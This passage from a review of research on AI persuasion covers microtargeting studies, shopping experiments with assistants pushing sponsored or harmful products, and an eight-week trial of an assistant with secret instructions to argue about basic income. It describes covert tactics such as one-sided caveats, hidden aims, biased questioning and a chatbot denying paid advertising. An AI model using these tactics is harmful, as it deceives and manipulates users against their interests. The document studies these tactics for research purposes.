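This raised the effect of two freely available models by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3. The smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, went from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o that was far larger and more expensive to run. For a fraudster with little computing power, this method is more promising than anything the same researchers found by personalising, though it requires collecting tens of thousands of conversations with measurements of opinion before and after.

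### Early tests of tailored messages

Microtargeting means choosing or writing a message to fit the traits of a small group or one person. Political campaigns did it long before language models existed, but writing a separate message for each voter cost too much. Language models remove most of that cost. The first experiments with them gave conflicting results, which *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) called "a fragmented picture". The models tested are now several generations old, so the experiments are mainly of interest for how the researchers used the information they had.

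Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024) found the clearest gain from personalisation, in four studies with 1,788 participants. They gave ChatGPT a short description of a psychological trait, such as a personality type or a set of moral values, and asked it to write a message for people with that trait. Topics ranged from consumer products to climate action. Messages that matched the reader's own profile did better than untailored messages. However, the researchers mostly measured participants' reactions to the messages, such as how persuasive they found them, rather than changes in their opinions.

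Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, also tailored messages to personality. They had ChatGPT rephrase political advertisements to suit people with particular traits and compared them with generic versions. The tailored advertisements were slightly more persuasive.

Demographic and political information helped less. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 participants' answers about themselves, and it wrote each person a message on the spot. The messages changed opinions, but any difference in persuasiveness between the tailored messages and GPT-4's untargeted ones was within the margin of error.

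A 2023 study by Ben Tappin and colleagues used existing advertisements rather than AI-written text. The researchers showed a large test group advertisements about one of two policies and used machine learning to work out which advertisement worked best on which kind of person. They then chose advertisements for new participants on that basis. This beat the alternatives, such as showing everyone the single best advertisement, by 70% or more on average. But most of the advantage came from one of the policies, and using several facts about each person worked no better than using one. The gain was smaller when the researchers used the method to decide which policy to raise with each person.

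Tappin and colleagues measured which people respond to which messages, whereas a language model given a description such as "female, 45, conservative" has to infer this. That may be why their gain from personalisation was larger than the gains from most AI-written messages.

### The 81.2% figure

The most often cited evidence that personalisation increases persuasion comes from a debating experiment. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, assigned 900 Americans a side on one of 30 questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another participant for ten minutes. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 was instructed to use these facts "astutely" to craft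 its arguments. The experiment measured how far participants moved towards their opponent's side on a five-point scale.

GPT-4 with the six facts raised the odds of higher agreement by 81.2% (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%), compared with a human opponent who did not have such facts. The figure therefore combines the effect of replacing a human with an AI and the effect of giving the opponent the facts.

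It is also a change in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half the people who debated a human ended up above some level of agreement, their odds would be 1 to 1. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 1.81 to 1, which is a probability of about 64%, an increase of 14 percentage points.

The effect of personalisation alone can be worked out from the paper's other results. GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by 21.9% compared with human debaters, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.487, so the facts raised GPT-4's own odds by about 49%. The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant, with a P value of 0.04. (A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were really no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.)

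That was a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, give a P value of 0.07 and a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. They now advise caution in crediting the advantage to personalisation. The data are compatible with both no gain from the six facts and a doubling of the odds, because the experiment had only 150 debates in each condition.

Two other findings in the paper count against a large effect. Human debaters who received the same six facts did no better than those who didn't. And on measures such as emotional tone and analytical language, GPT-4's writing was very similar with and without the facts, although these measures could miss a better choice of argument.

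Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) describe this comparison correctly in the literature review of *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, but in their sample-size calculation they treat the figure as an "81.2% increase in the probability of persuasion with personalization". The figure is an increase in odds, relative to a human comparison group. In their own experiment, texts that GPT-4 tailored to each participant's profile changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. They did not test untailored GPT-4 texts, so the experiment shows how persuasive the model's tailored texts were but not how much the tailoring contributed.

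### The largest test of personalisation

The British experiments had enough participants to detect a small effect. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal information, each against a version of the same system without it:

- They added the participant's starting opinion, and the participant's written explanation of it, to the model's prompt.
- They trained models on past conversations together with opinions, explanations and nine further facts, including age, education, party and how much the person trusted AI.
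- They gave the same information to the reward model that picked the most persuasive reply.

This is more informative than six demographic facts, since a model that knows why someone holds a view can respond to that reason. Even so, personalisation added only 0.43 points on the 100-point scale (interval 0.22 to 0.64), about 5% of the unpersonalised effect of 8.5 points. The interval excludes zero, so personalisation probably did help a little. None of the three methods added more than one point in any experiment.

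The table compares this with the other changes that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. The figures come from different parts of the study, so small differences between them mean little.

| Change | Extra persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Giving the system information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Instructions to use facts, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
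| A reward model for persuasion, added to freely available models | 2.3 |
| A conversation instead of a written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o, compared with its August 2024 version | 3.5 |

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o changed the model's persuasiveness about eight times as much as personalisation did. An operator who wanted to sway voters with these models would have gained more by choosing the more persuasive version than by profiling them.

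The researchers assigned each conversation a strategy at random, so the reward model could only select among replies that followed that strategy. It could not match the strategy to the person, for example by using a story for one and statistics for another. Tappin and colleagues' results suggest that targeting helps when it involves choosing between quite different messages, so a system that could switch strategies might gain more than 0.43 points.

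### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because researchers measured different things. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes of earlier research that making people like a message more does not necessarily change their attitudes. A message that matches someone's personality may get a higher rating because it is pleasant to read. The large gains found by Matz and colleagues and the small ones found in Britain could therefore both be correct.

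An unpersonalised chatbot can also tailor its replies to some extent, because users tell it what they think and why. By the third turn, it may have as much relevant information as a chatbot that started with a profile. Experiments on dialogue therefore measure what a profile adds to the information the chatbot gathers during the conversation. In the transcripts that Chen and colleagues analysed, asking about the user's situation and replying directly to the user's claims were both associated with larger shifts in opinion, and neither requires a stored profile. An advertisement or a single message cannot adapt in this way, so a profile should matter more there. But Hackenburg and Margetts tested single messages and found no clear gain from personalisation, so the conversational format cannot be the whole explanation.

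The kind of personal information used may also matter. Age and gender are poor predictors of which argument will persuade someone, and personality or moral values might be better. The evidence is weak, because the studies that used psychological profiles also tended to test single messages, and no large experiment has varied the type of information while holding everything else constant.

A campaign that personalises its messages using inaccurate profiles could do worse than one that sends everybody the same message. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed about 1,300 people appeals from cancer charities and let them donate part of a 10-cent bonus. Some appeals were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some were written for a very different person. The tailored appeals did better than the generic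 ones in one of the two experiments, and the mismatched appeals did worse than the generic ones in the other.

Personal details may also substitute for stronger material. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a chatbot that personalised its side of a debate was less persuasive than a short written argument, but a system that combined personalisation with made-up statistics consistently beat written arguments. This fits the British finding that persuasion depends mostly on information. In the debating experiment, GPT-4 had only a sentence or two per stage, which left little room for evidence, so choosing the right point for the listener may have mattered more.

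Microtargeting can work only if different people respond differently to the same argument. If an argument for a higher minimum wage moves a young Democrat and an old Republican by about the same amount, even though they start with very different views, knowing which of them is listening helps little. Salvi and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how much responses differ, but that most scholars accept that microtargeting persuades. The British result suggests that on ordinary policy issues the differences are small, or at least that the models of early 2025 couldn't exploit them.

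That may not hold for every kind of profile. The profiles in these experiments came from a questionnaire that took a few minutes. None of the experiments gave the AI the months of past conversations that a big provider may hold, or used a reward model fitted to one person's choices. Newer models may also make better use of the same facts. Chen and colleagues found that persuasiveness has risen, but they didn't test versions with and without a profile.

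### What a paid conversation leaves out

Unlike the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, all these experiments guarantee the AI an audience. Salvi and colleagues paid £2.50 for a session of about 16 minutes. The British participants received a fixed fee and could stop after two turns. They stayed for seven on average, which suggests that they found the discussion interesting, but they had signed up for a study and had nothing else to do in that window. Hackenburg and colleagues consider the guaranteed audience perhaps the most important constraint on their results, because long, information-heavy conversations persuade best and may be the hardest to get people to have outside a study.

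The participants also heard only one side. In an election, a voter who has talked to a chatbot that argues for one candidate will still see the other candidate's advertisements, read the news and argue with relatives. If both campaigns use equally persuasive AI, some of the effects may cancel out.

Other features of the experiments could make the estimates too low. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, and this may have put them on their guard. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, warnings that a chatbot favoured the other party made it less persuasive. People who already trust an assistant for recipes and medical questions would get no such warning, and the assistant could return to the subject many times.

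## Shopping experiments with assistants that promote sponsored products

People who ask an assistant what to buy usually want a recommendation, so a company can promote its product without having to raise the subject. Shopping experiments can also record what people choose, whereas most of the political experiments recorded only what people said they thought. The shopping experiments show that an assistant instructed to sell can change many people's choices, but they provide much less evidence about whether knowing the customer helps it sell.

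### The e-book experiment

Salvi and colleagues ran their e-book experiment in January and February 2026. The 2,012 participants chose from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle books, costing $7.40 on average, and expected to receive the book they picked. (The researchers found out afterwards that they couldn't deliver the books, and paid participants the retail price instead.)

Some participants used an ordinary search page, while the others talked to an assistant that ran on one of five leading models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3. Each time the assistant searched the catalogue, the software returned the five closest matches and randomly chose one to be sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, so if participants chose them well over 20% of the time,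 the promotion must be the cause.

There were five conditions:

- **Search placement:** the search page put sponsored books at the top without saying so.
- **Chat placement:** the assistant showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- **Persuasion:** the layout was the same, but the assistant had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored book.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the assistant had the same aim, but participants received a warning that it would promote some products, and those products carried a "Sponsored" label.
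- **Concealed persuasion:** the assistant had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
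| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Replacing the search page with a chat added 4.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Telling the assistant to persuade users added another 34.4 points, so most of the increase came from the model's advocacy. The five models did not differ significantly from one another, so the result doesn't depend on one company's product.

### Praise for one book, caveats for the rest

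To find out how the assistants persuaded participants, the researchers had three language models classify the book descriptions in the persuasive conversations, and checked the method against their own judgements. In the plain persuasion condition, the assistants almost always described sponsored books in glowing terms, but rarely described other books that way. They also linked sponsored books to the participant's stated tastes more often than other books, by 65 percentage points. The assistants rarely made outright false claims.

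The assistants also talked down the unsponsored books. They were 55 points more likely to attach a caveat or warning to an unsponsored book than to a sponsored one, and 42 points more likely to describe it flatly. Of all the tactics, these two were most strongly associated with participants choosing a sponsored book. With other tactics held equal, an assistant that gave caveats only to unsponsored books was about 21 points more likely to get a sponsored book chosen than one that treated all the books alike. The figure was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for appeals to the participant's tastes. However, the assistants chose their own tactics, so some of these associations may reflect participants who were already easy to persuade.

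One-sided caveats are hard to object to individually. A warning that a novel starts slowly may be true, and the bias appears only when someone compares the assistant's descriptions of all the books. A rule against false advertising claims would not cover most of this bias.

When the assistants had to hide their aim, they cut back on these tactics. They wrote more about the unsponsored books and appealed less to the participant's tastes. This made them harder to detect but also 20.5 points less persuasive. Even so, people chose sponsored books nearly twice as often as with the search page.

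### What shoppers noticed, and what labels changed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias. The low scores come mostly from these participants. In the persuasion condition, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, but about 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

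*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which a larger share of participants noticed the steering. An assistant based on GPT-4 steered people towards one of two products in an imaginary purchase, and 61% noticed. One-sided advice is probably easier to spot when there are only two options. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product, and the effect remained significant even among those who noticed the steering.

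This may help to explain why the "Sponsored" labels had so little effect in the e-book experiment. They lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers had planned for enough participants to detect a difference of about 10 points, so the experiment could have missed a smaller effect. A rough calculation from their standard errors gives a range from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 1. They also recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. But even if the labels had lowered the share by 12 points, people would still have chosen sponsored books far more often with the assistant than with the search page.

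Detection accuracy reached only 35.1% with labels. The question was about bias, so this figure doesn't measure how many people noticed the labels. Someone can see that a book is sponsored without concluding that the advice about it is slanted.

Users do miss other labels. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers while helping with everyday tasks such as meal plans and travel itineraries. It inferred each user's likely age, occupation, interests and personality from the conversation, and mentioned a product that suited the topic. Each of the 179 participants saw either no advertisements, unlabelled ones, or ones with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. Of the 58 people in the labelled groups, 29 neither noticed nor clicked the link, and at most four clicked it. More people asked the chatbot about the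 advertisements than clicked the link, and one of them complained that the chatbot had at first denied being paid to advertise.

When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, people who saw unlabelled advertisements rated it as more helpful and credible than people who saw none. Some of them mistook the product links for sources. Each group had only about 30 people, so the difference in ratings is uncertain. In one case, while drafting a cover letter for a teacher, the chatbot added a sentence saying that the applicant used Canva, a design service the chatbot was promoting.

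Tang and Shin (2026) conclude in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising. Their experiment provides good evidence that the advertising can be covert, but it recorded opinions of the chatbot and its products, not purchases. It also put the advertising inside the answer, whereas a ChatGPT advertisement from May 2026, reproduced in *Advertising in AI Chatbots* by the advertising trade association NAI, was labelled and appeared separately below the answer.

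### Whether buyers were worse off

People who are steered towards a book may still end up with one they value. To test this, Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar to give up the book they had chosen. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no significant differences between conditions. The researchers take this as a sign that the assistants created genuine conviction.

However, the test is weak. In every condition, about two-thirds of people preferred one dollar to a book that typically cost seven dollars, so most of them can't have cared much about the book they had picked. The software also chose sponsored books at random from among the closest matches, so people lost little by accepting the assistant's suggestion.

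The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let people choose again. In the persuasion conditions, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels, so they evidently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

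Other experiments tested whether shoppers lose money. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy a piece of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Zac and Gal report in ProMarket, a publication on competition and economics, that people who used ChatGPT or Gemini spent more than those who used ordinary search. Those whose assistant had instructions to push more expensive items spent the most, over a euro extra on average. The products they bought had no better user ratings.

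ChatGPT and Gemini had no sponsor or instructions to sell here. They raised spending partly by recommending well-known brands, whereas Amazon's search favours bestsellers. An assistant can therefore cost its users money without anyone intending it. However, user ratings are a crude measure of quality, and some buyers may have preferred the well-known brands. *Splurging with Alexa* (Park, Han and Sela, 2026) found a similar tendency with voice assistants. Across eleven studies, people shopping by voice were more likely to choose expensive upgrades than people using a screen or text.

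### Inferior and fraudulent products

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, designed a choice with a right answer, whereas it is hard to call someone's choice of book or T-shirt wrong. Participants first decided how much to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary share index. One fund charged 2 units on each payment and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3%.

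Before any growth, someone who invests 100 units at a time has 98 left after the first fund's purchase fee and 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 after its final fee. The second fund leaves 94 × 0.97 = 91.2. Both amounts grow at the same rate, so the second fund is better for this investor however the market performs. For anyone investing 66 units or fewer at a time, the first is better. The researchers could therefore classify every choice as right or wrong without knowing how much risk a person wanted to take.

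Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. A chatbot based on GPT-5 mini raised this to 87.2% when instructed to promote the better fund, and lowered it to 34.4% when instructed to promote the worse one. Untrained human advisers, who earned a commission if they succeeded, were less effective in both directions, at 80.1% and 48.8%.

In another condition, investors were told that the chatbot came from their bank, and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on the investor's choice. This disclosure made no significant difference, and 35.2% chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted the worse one. However, investors weren't told which fund earned the bonus, so they couldn't easily correct for it. The stakes were also small, since the expected cost of choosing the worse fund, calculated from the experiment's fees and returns, was under ten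 pence.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that came closer to fraud. Part of the experiment, which had 233 participants in all, involved choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss drug and an online clothes shop. For each, one option suited the imaginary customer and three were harmful. One harmful option was modelled on an online scam. It did not exist, was unusually cheap, could only be pre-ordered and had few or no reviews. Another was over budget and had needless features, and the third hid its real cost in a subscription.

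When an assistant secretly aimed to promote one of the harmful options, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases, compared with 28.3% with a neutral assistant. (These figures are from the paper's results section; its abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%.) Also giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics didn't increase the rate. The rates combine all three kinds of harmful option, so they don't show how many people would fall for the scam. Participants were also choosing for an invented customer and risked none of their own money, and people may be more careful with their savings.

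Experiments on real fraud will probably remain rare. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers cannot ethically inflict real harm on participants, so their own tests in finance and health involved only minor harms. Tests on models alone avoid this problem but can't show how people would respond. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested sponsored recommendations in twelve models and included a harmful sponsored product, but it had no human shoppers.

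### Does knowing the customer help to sell?

None of these shopping experiments compares a personalised seller with an otherwise identical unpersonalised one, so none can show what effect personalisation had. In the e-book experiment, every assistant could learn a participant's tastes during the chat, but none started with a profile. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, the chatbot targeted all of its advertisements, so there were no generic ones to compare them with. Sabour and colleagues gave the participant's personality traits to every assistant, including the neutral one.

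*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements that a language model and human experts wrote for people with particular personality traits. The 400 participants preferred the AI's versions 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. In a second study with 800 people, AI advertisements built on general appeals, such as expert authority or popularity, beat the human ones by 59.1% to 40.9%.

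Both studies compare AI with human authors, so neither tests whether tailored advertisements work better than generic ones. The studies also used different people and different kinds of advertisement, so their two percentages don't show that general appeals work better than tailoring. The closest evidence is still the work by Sandra Matz and colleagues on messages matched to a reader's psychological profile, some of which were about consumer products. But that work tested single messages, so it doesn't show what a profile would add to a sales conversation.

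Salvi and colleagues suggest that their results may understate what a real advertiser could do, because they picked sponsored books at random instead of matching them to the customer. That is plausible, but better matching would also mean the customer loses less, as in the earlier vacuum cleaner example. A seller of worthless products has no good match to offer, and would gain more from knowing who is easily persuaded. Sabour and colleagues found that people with lower self-esteem were somewhat more likely to switch to harmful options, but they didn't test whether an assistant could use this information to influence people more effectively.

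An assistant can also misuse personalisation through the questions it asks. An assistant promoting a light laptop with a poor battery can ask how much weight matters and never mention battery life. Its recommendation would fit the customer's honest answers but not their full preferences. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this on 40 simulated shopping tasks, with a language model making the final choice. When the assistant asked neutral questions, the model chose the sponsored product in 40% of tasks, and in each of these it was the best option. When the questions were designed to favour the sponsor, the rate rose to 70%, and all 12 additional choices left the simulated shopper worse off.

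A shopper would find this hard to notice, because the assistant appears interested in their needs. It is unknown whether this would work on people, since a human shopper might bring up battery life without being asked.

### From one chat to ordinary shopping

The largest effects come from experiments that required people to choose something. Participants in the e-book experiment had to pick a book and had agreed not to look up the books online. Ordinary shoppers can read reviews, compare prices, or buy nothing. They can also use the same assistant for months, which might build trust or give them time to notice that it keeps recommending the same companies.

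Records from people using assistants in daily life suggest much smaller effects. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) examined browsing records and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini conversations shared by volunteers. When an assistant recommended a brand that the user had shown no recent interest in, 7.2% of users searched for the brand on Google in the following week, compared with 2.9% in similar earlier periods. The share visiting a retailer's page for the brand rose from 0.8% to 1.8%.

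Searches rose far less for similar brands that the assistant hadn't named, so a general interest in, say, running shoes doesn't explain the result. But the study did not assign recommendations at random, and some users may already have been leaning towards the brand during the conversation. Iannelli and Ai also work for Scrunch AI, which measures how assistants affect consumers and so has an interest in finding an effect. The records don't show purchases, and the study did not test paid promotion. An assistant instructed to sell might well persuade more users, though the large majority in these records did not even look the brand up.

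## Field trials lasting days and weeks

Most participants in the political and shopping experiments talked to an unfamiliar assistant once, about a task the researchers had set. Field trials last longer, and in the largest, participants mostly chose what to use the assistant for. Such trials can show how often an assistant with a hidden aim gets a chance to pursue it, and how people change as they get used to an assistant that knows them. Researchers have so far studied these questions separately. The main trial of covert persuasion didn't vary personalisation, and the trials that did have mostly reported on closeness and trust, not changes in opinion.

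### An assistant with a secret position

For their eight-week trial, Velez and colleagues built an assistant with the common features of a commercial one, such as web search, file uploads and voice conversations. In the summer of 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. They asked participants who already used AI to bring a "handoff document", in which their usual assistant set out their instructions and preferences. The platform added this document to its system prompt.

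Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the assistant and were paid for weekly tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Over this period, their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active participants into groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people had an assistant with secret instructions about universal basic income, and the other 1,738 had the same assistant without those instructions. The researchers assigned 632 of those 1,738 to have one openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a chatbot inside the final survey. About four in five of them answered the survey. Everyone received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations on any subject.

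The assistant's secret instructions were to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, mention basic income in passing, and add a sentence or two against the user's position. It could do this at most once per conversation and "only when it fits organically". A second model checked these additions, and if one at the end of a reply seemed forced, the platform deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

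Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected opinions about it to be easy to move. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and it relates to everyday worries about work and money. It is also a policy that AI companies might have reason to promote, as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

The models themselves could change people's opinions. In a separate test with 1,000 people, a single conversation about basic income with DeepSeek V3.2, the platform's default model, moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations. A conversation with Claude Sonnet 5, which participants could choose instead, moved it by 0.82.

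### How much of the argument reached people

The group with the secret instructions held 92,308 conversations, or about 65 per person. The assistant mentioned basic income in 3.4% of them, slightly more than two per person. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic. The added news story and conversation starters then helped raise the share to 60%, which the researchers estimate would have taken another 11 weeks without them.

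A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, judged that the assistant had gone beyond mentioning the policy and argued its assigned side at least once with only 44% of the group. Arguments against basic income were harder to introduce than arguments for it, and often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits.

Both users' lack of interest in the topic and the assistant's cautious instructions seem to have limited the campaign. According to another classifier, each person had about 18 conversations in which something they wrote could have led the assistant to raise basic income, but it did so in only 11% of these. Some of these openings were probably poor, but the figures still suggest that a company willing to be more obvious could have raised the subject far more often.

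It would have had fewer opportunities on most political issues. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. Immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. Only about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterm elections, even though they were weeks away.

### Why rarity is only part of the explanation

The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The secret instructions raised a person's chance of having a persuasive conversation by only 51 percentage points, and correcting for this raises the covert effect to about 0.07 (0.034 ÷ 0.51). Velez and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval for the corrected figure at 0 to 0.136, so even the upper end is well below 0.36.

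If the covert argument had moved each person it reached by 0.36, the average for the whole group would have been about 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18, five times the actual result. The gap between the two methods is roughly tenfold because the covert campaign reached only about half of its targets, which accounts for a factor of two, and moved those it reached only about a fifth as far.

The effect was weaker partly because the covert arguments were short. In a typical covert conversation that raised the subject, the sentences naming basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The user had also come for help with something else and may have skimmed past these sentences.

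Repeating the argument didn't seem to help. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion that person would provide. The third of the covert group with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The two thirds differed by only about one short argument per person, so the result is weak evidence about what dozens of repetitions would do.

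Some of the covert effect may also have faded before the final survey. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but some participants in the covert group had last seen an argument weeks earlier. The table shows the covert effect, in standard deviations, among people who had raised a suitable topic shortly before the survey.

| Respondents | Average effect | Estimated effect on people the argument reached |
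|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.034 | 0.068 |
| Had an opening in the previous seven days | 0.059 | 0.087 |
| Had an opening in the previous 24 hours | 0.099 | 0.14 |

The pattern fits an effect that fades within days. However, people who often raise economic topics may differ from others in how easily they change their minds, and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results. Even the highest figure is only about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect.

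The effect of a longer discussion also fades. In the side experiment on social media, the initial effect was 0.17 standard deviations. About three-fifths of it remained after three weeks, but nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it had fallen to 0.03 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Velez and colleagues had planned another survey on basic income four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect of 0.36 would have lasted. The tenfold gap compares the remaining effect of an eight-week campaign with the immediate effect of one conversation, and the gap might have been smaller a month later.

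### What users noticed

Participants with the secretly instructed assistant agreed slightly more strongly than the control group that their assistant was trying to persuade them and that it felt biased, by about 0.12 to 0.13 of a point on a five-point scale. They were also less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it, by about 0.14 of a point. By comparison, the openly persuasive chatbot scored more than 1.5 standard deviations higher than a neutral one on "trying to persuade me".

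Their trust in the assistant and the number of messages they sent didn't differ detectably from those of other participants. The researchers were paying them to continue, though, so the number of messages is a poor guide to whether real customers would leave. The averages also can't show whether a few people felt strongly that the assistant was biased or many faintly suspected it.

A company that argued more forcefully would probably annoy more users. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that had prompted a covert argument, generated a new reply to each using the instructions for open persuasion, and scored both replies with a reward model. The covert reply scored higher in 67% of all pairs, and in 80% of the pairs where the open reply also raised basic income. A company could therefore face a trade-off between changing people's minds and keeping them as customers, although a reward model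 only predicts what real users would like.

### How far the result applies elsewhere

Covert persuasion was easier in this trial than it would normally be. Basic income is an obscure issue that an assistant can raise naturally in many conversations, and the researchers added features to create more opportunities. They also paid people to use the assistant. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election.

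Other features of the trial made persuasion harder. The instructions were deliberately restrained, and nobody had trained the models to be more persuasive, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues had done so with a reward model. The assistant was not told to favour biased sources when it searched the web for information on basic income. Participants had used it for only four weeks before the campaign began, whereas some people have used a commercial assistant for years. The consent form had also warned participants that they might see persuasive information, which may have made them more suspicious.

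Because participants in every group could import a profile, the trial doesn't show whether personalisation helps covert persuasion. The secret instructions depended on only one fact about the user, their position on basic income. An assistant that used months of past conversations to choose its arguments, or when to make them, might be more persuasive, but nobody has tested this in a trial of this kind.

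Velez and colleagues point out that 0.034 standard deviations is comparable to the effect of campaign advertisements on how favourably voters see a candidate, and that covert persuasion with effects of this size could matter in a close election. Their argument is sound, because a company with tens of millions of users needs to move only a small share of them. But the estimate comes from an issue on which opinions should be easier to influence than a choice between two well-known candidates.

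A company would also push everyone in the same direction, whereas the assistant in the trial argued against whatever each person believed. Opponents of basic income moved by 0.057 standard deviations and supporters by 0.022, partly because the assistant could more easily insert arguments for the policy. A real campaign's influence could therefore depend on which side it took.

The trial helps to explain a puzzle that Tadepalli (2026) had raised a week before it appeared, in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. Tadepalli argued that if AI is as persuasive as studies suggest, and every campaign and intelligence agency can use it, its effects should be visible by now, but there is no evidence of them. Studies have produced impressive results. In one of the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 outdid professional fundraisers, raising the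 share of people who gave to a charity by 6 percentage points. Like Tadepalli, Simon (2026) had questioned what such results mean outside studies, suggesting in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that it may be hard to turn this ability into real influence.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence, because successful covert persuasion would leave few traces. The field trial is better evidence, because the researchers knew which participants' assistants had secret instructions and what those assistants wrote.

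### Five days of personalised advice

Akbulut and colleagues randomised personalisation, but their assistant was not given anything to promote. On each of the five days, their 992 participants talked with it for 15 to 20 minutes about a set topic, such as setting boundaries or how they show affection. The assistant drew on a memory, a questionnaire or, in the control group, neither. Participants rated the version with memory as 0.67 standard deviations more personalised than the control version, and the version with the questionnaire as 0.79 more.

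Participants didn't feel closer to the personalised assistants, however. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session in every group, or 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth. Averaged over the five days, people whose assistant had a memory felt 0.03 points closer to it than the control group felt to theirs, and those with the questionnaire version felt 0.06 points closer. Chance could easily explain both differences. A rough calculation from the paper's standard errors suggests that the true differences are unlikely to be much above 0.3 points, so personalisation probably added no more than about half as much closeness as five days of use did. Participants also found all three assistants more competent and more useful as the week went on.

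Repeated use is the most likely explanation for these increases, but the trial doesn't prove it. Everybody used an assistant every day, so there was no group with less exposure to compare them with. The topic also changed daily, and some topics may have led to warmer conversations than others. The analysis left out people who dropped out, and they may have liked the assistant less.

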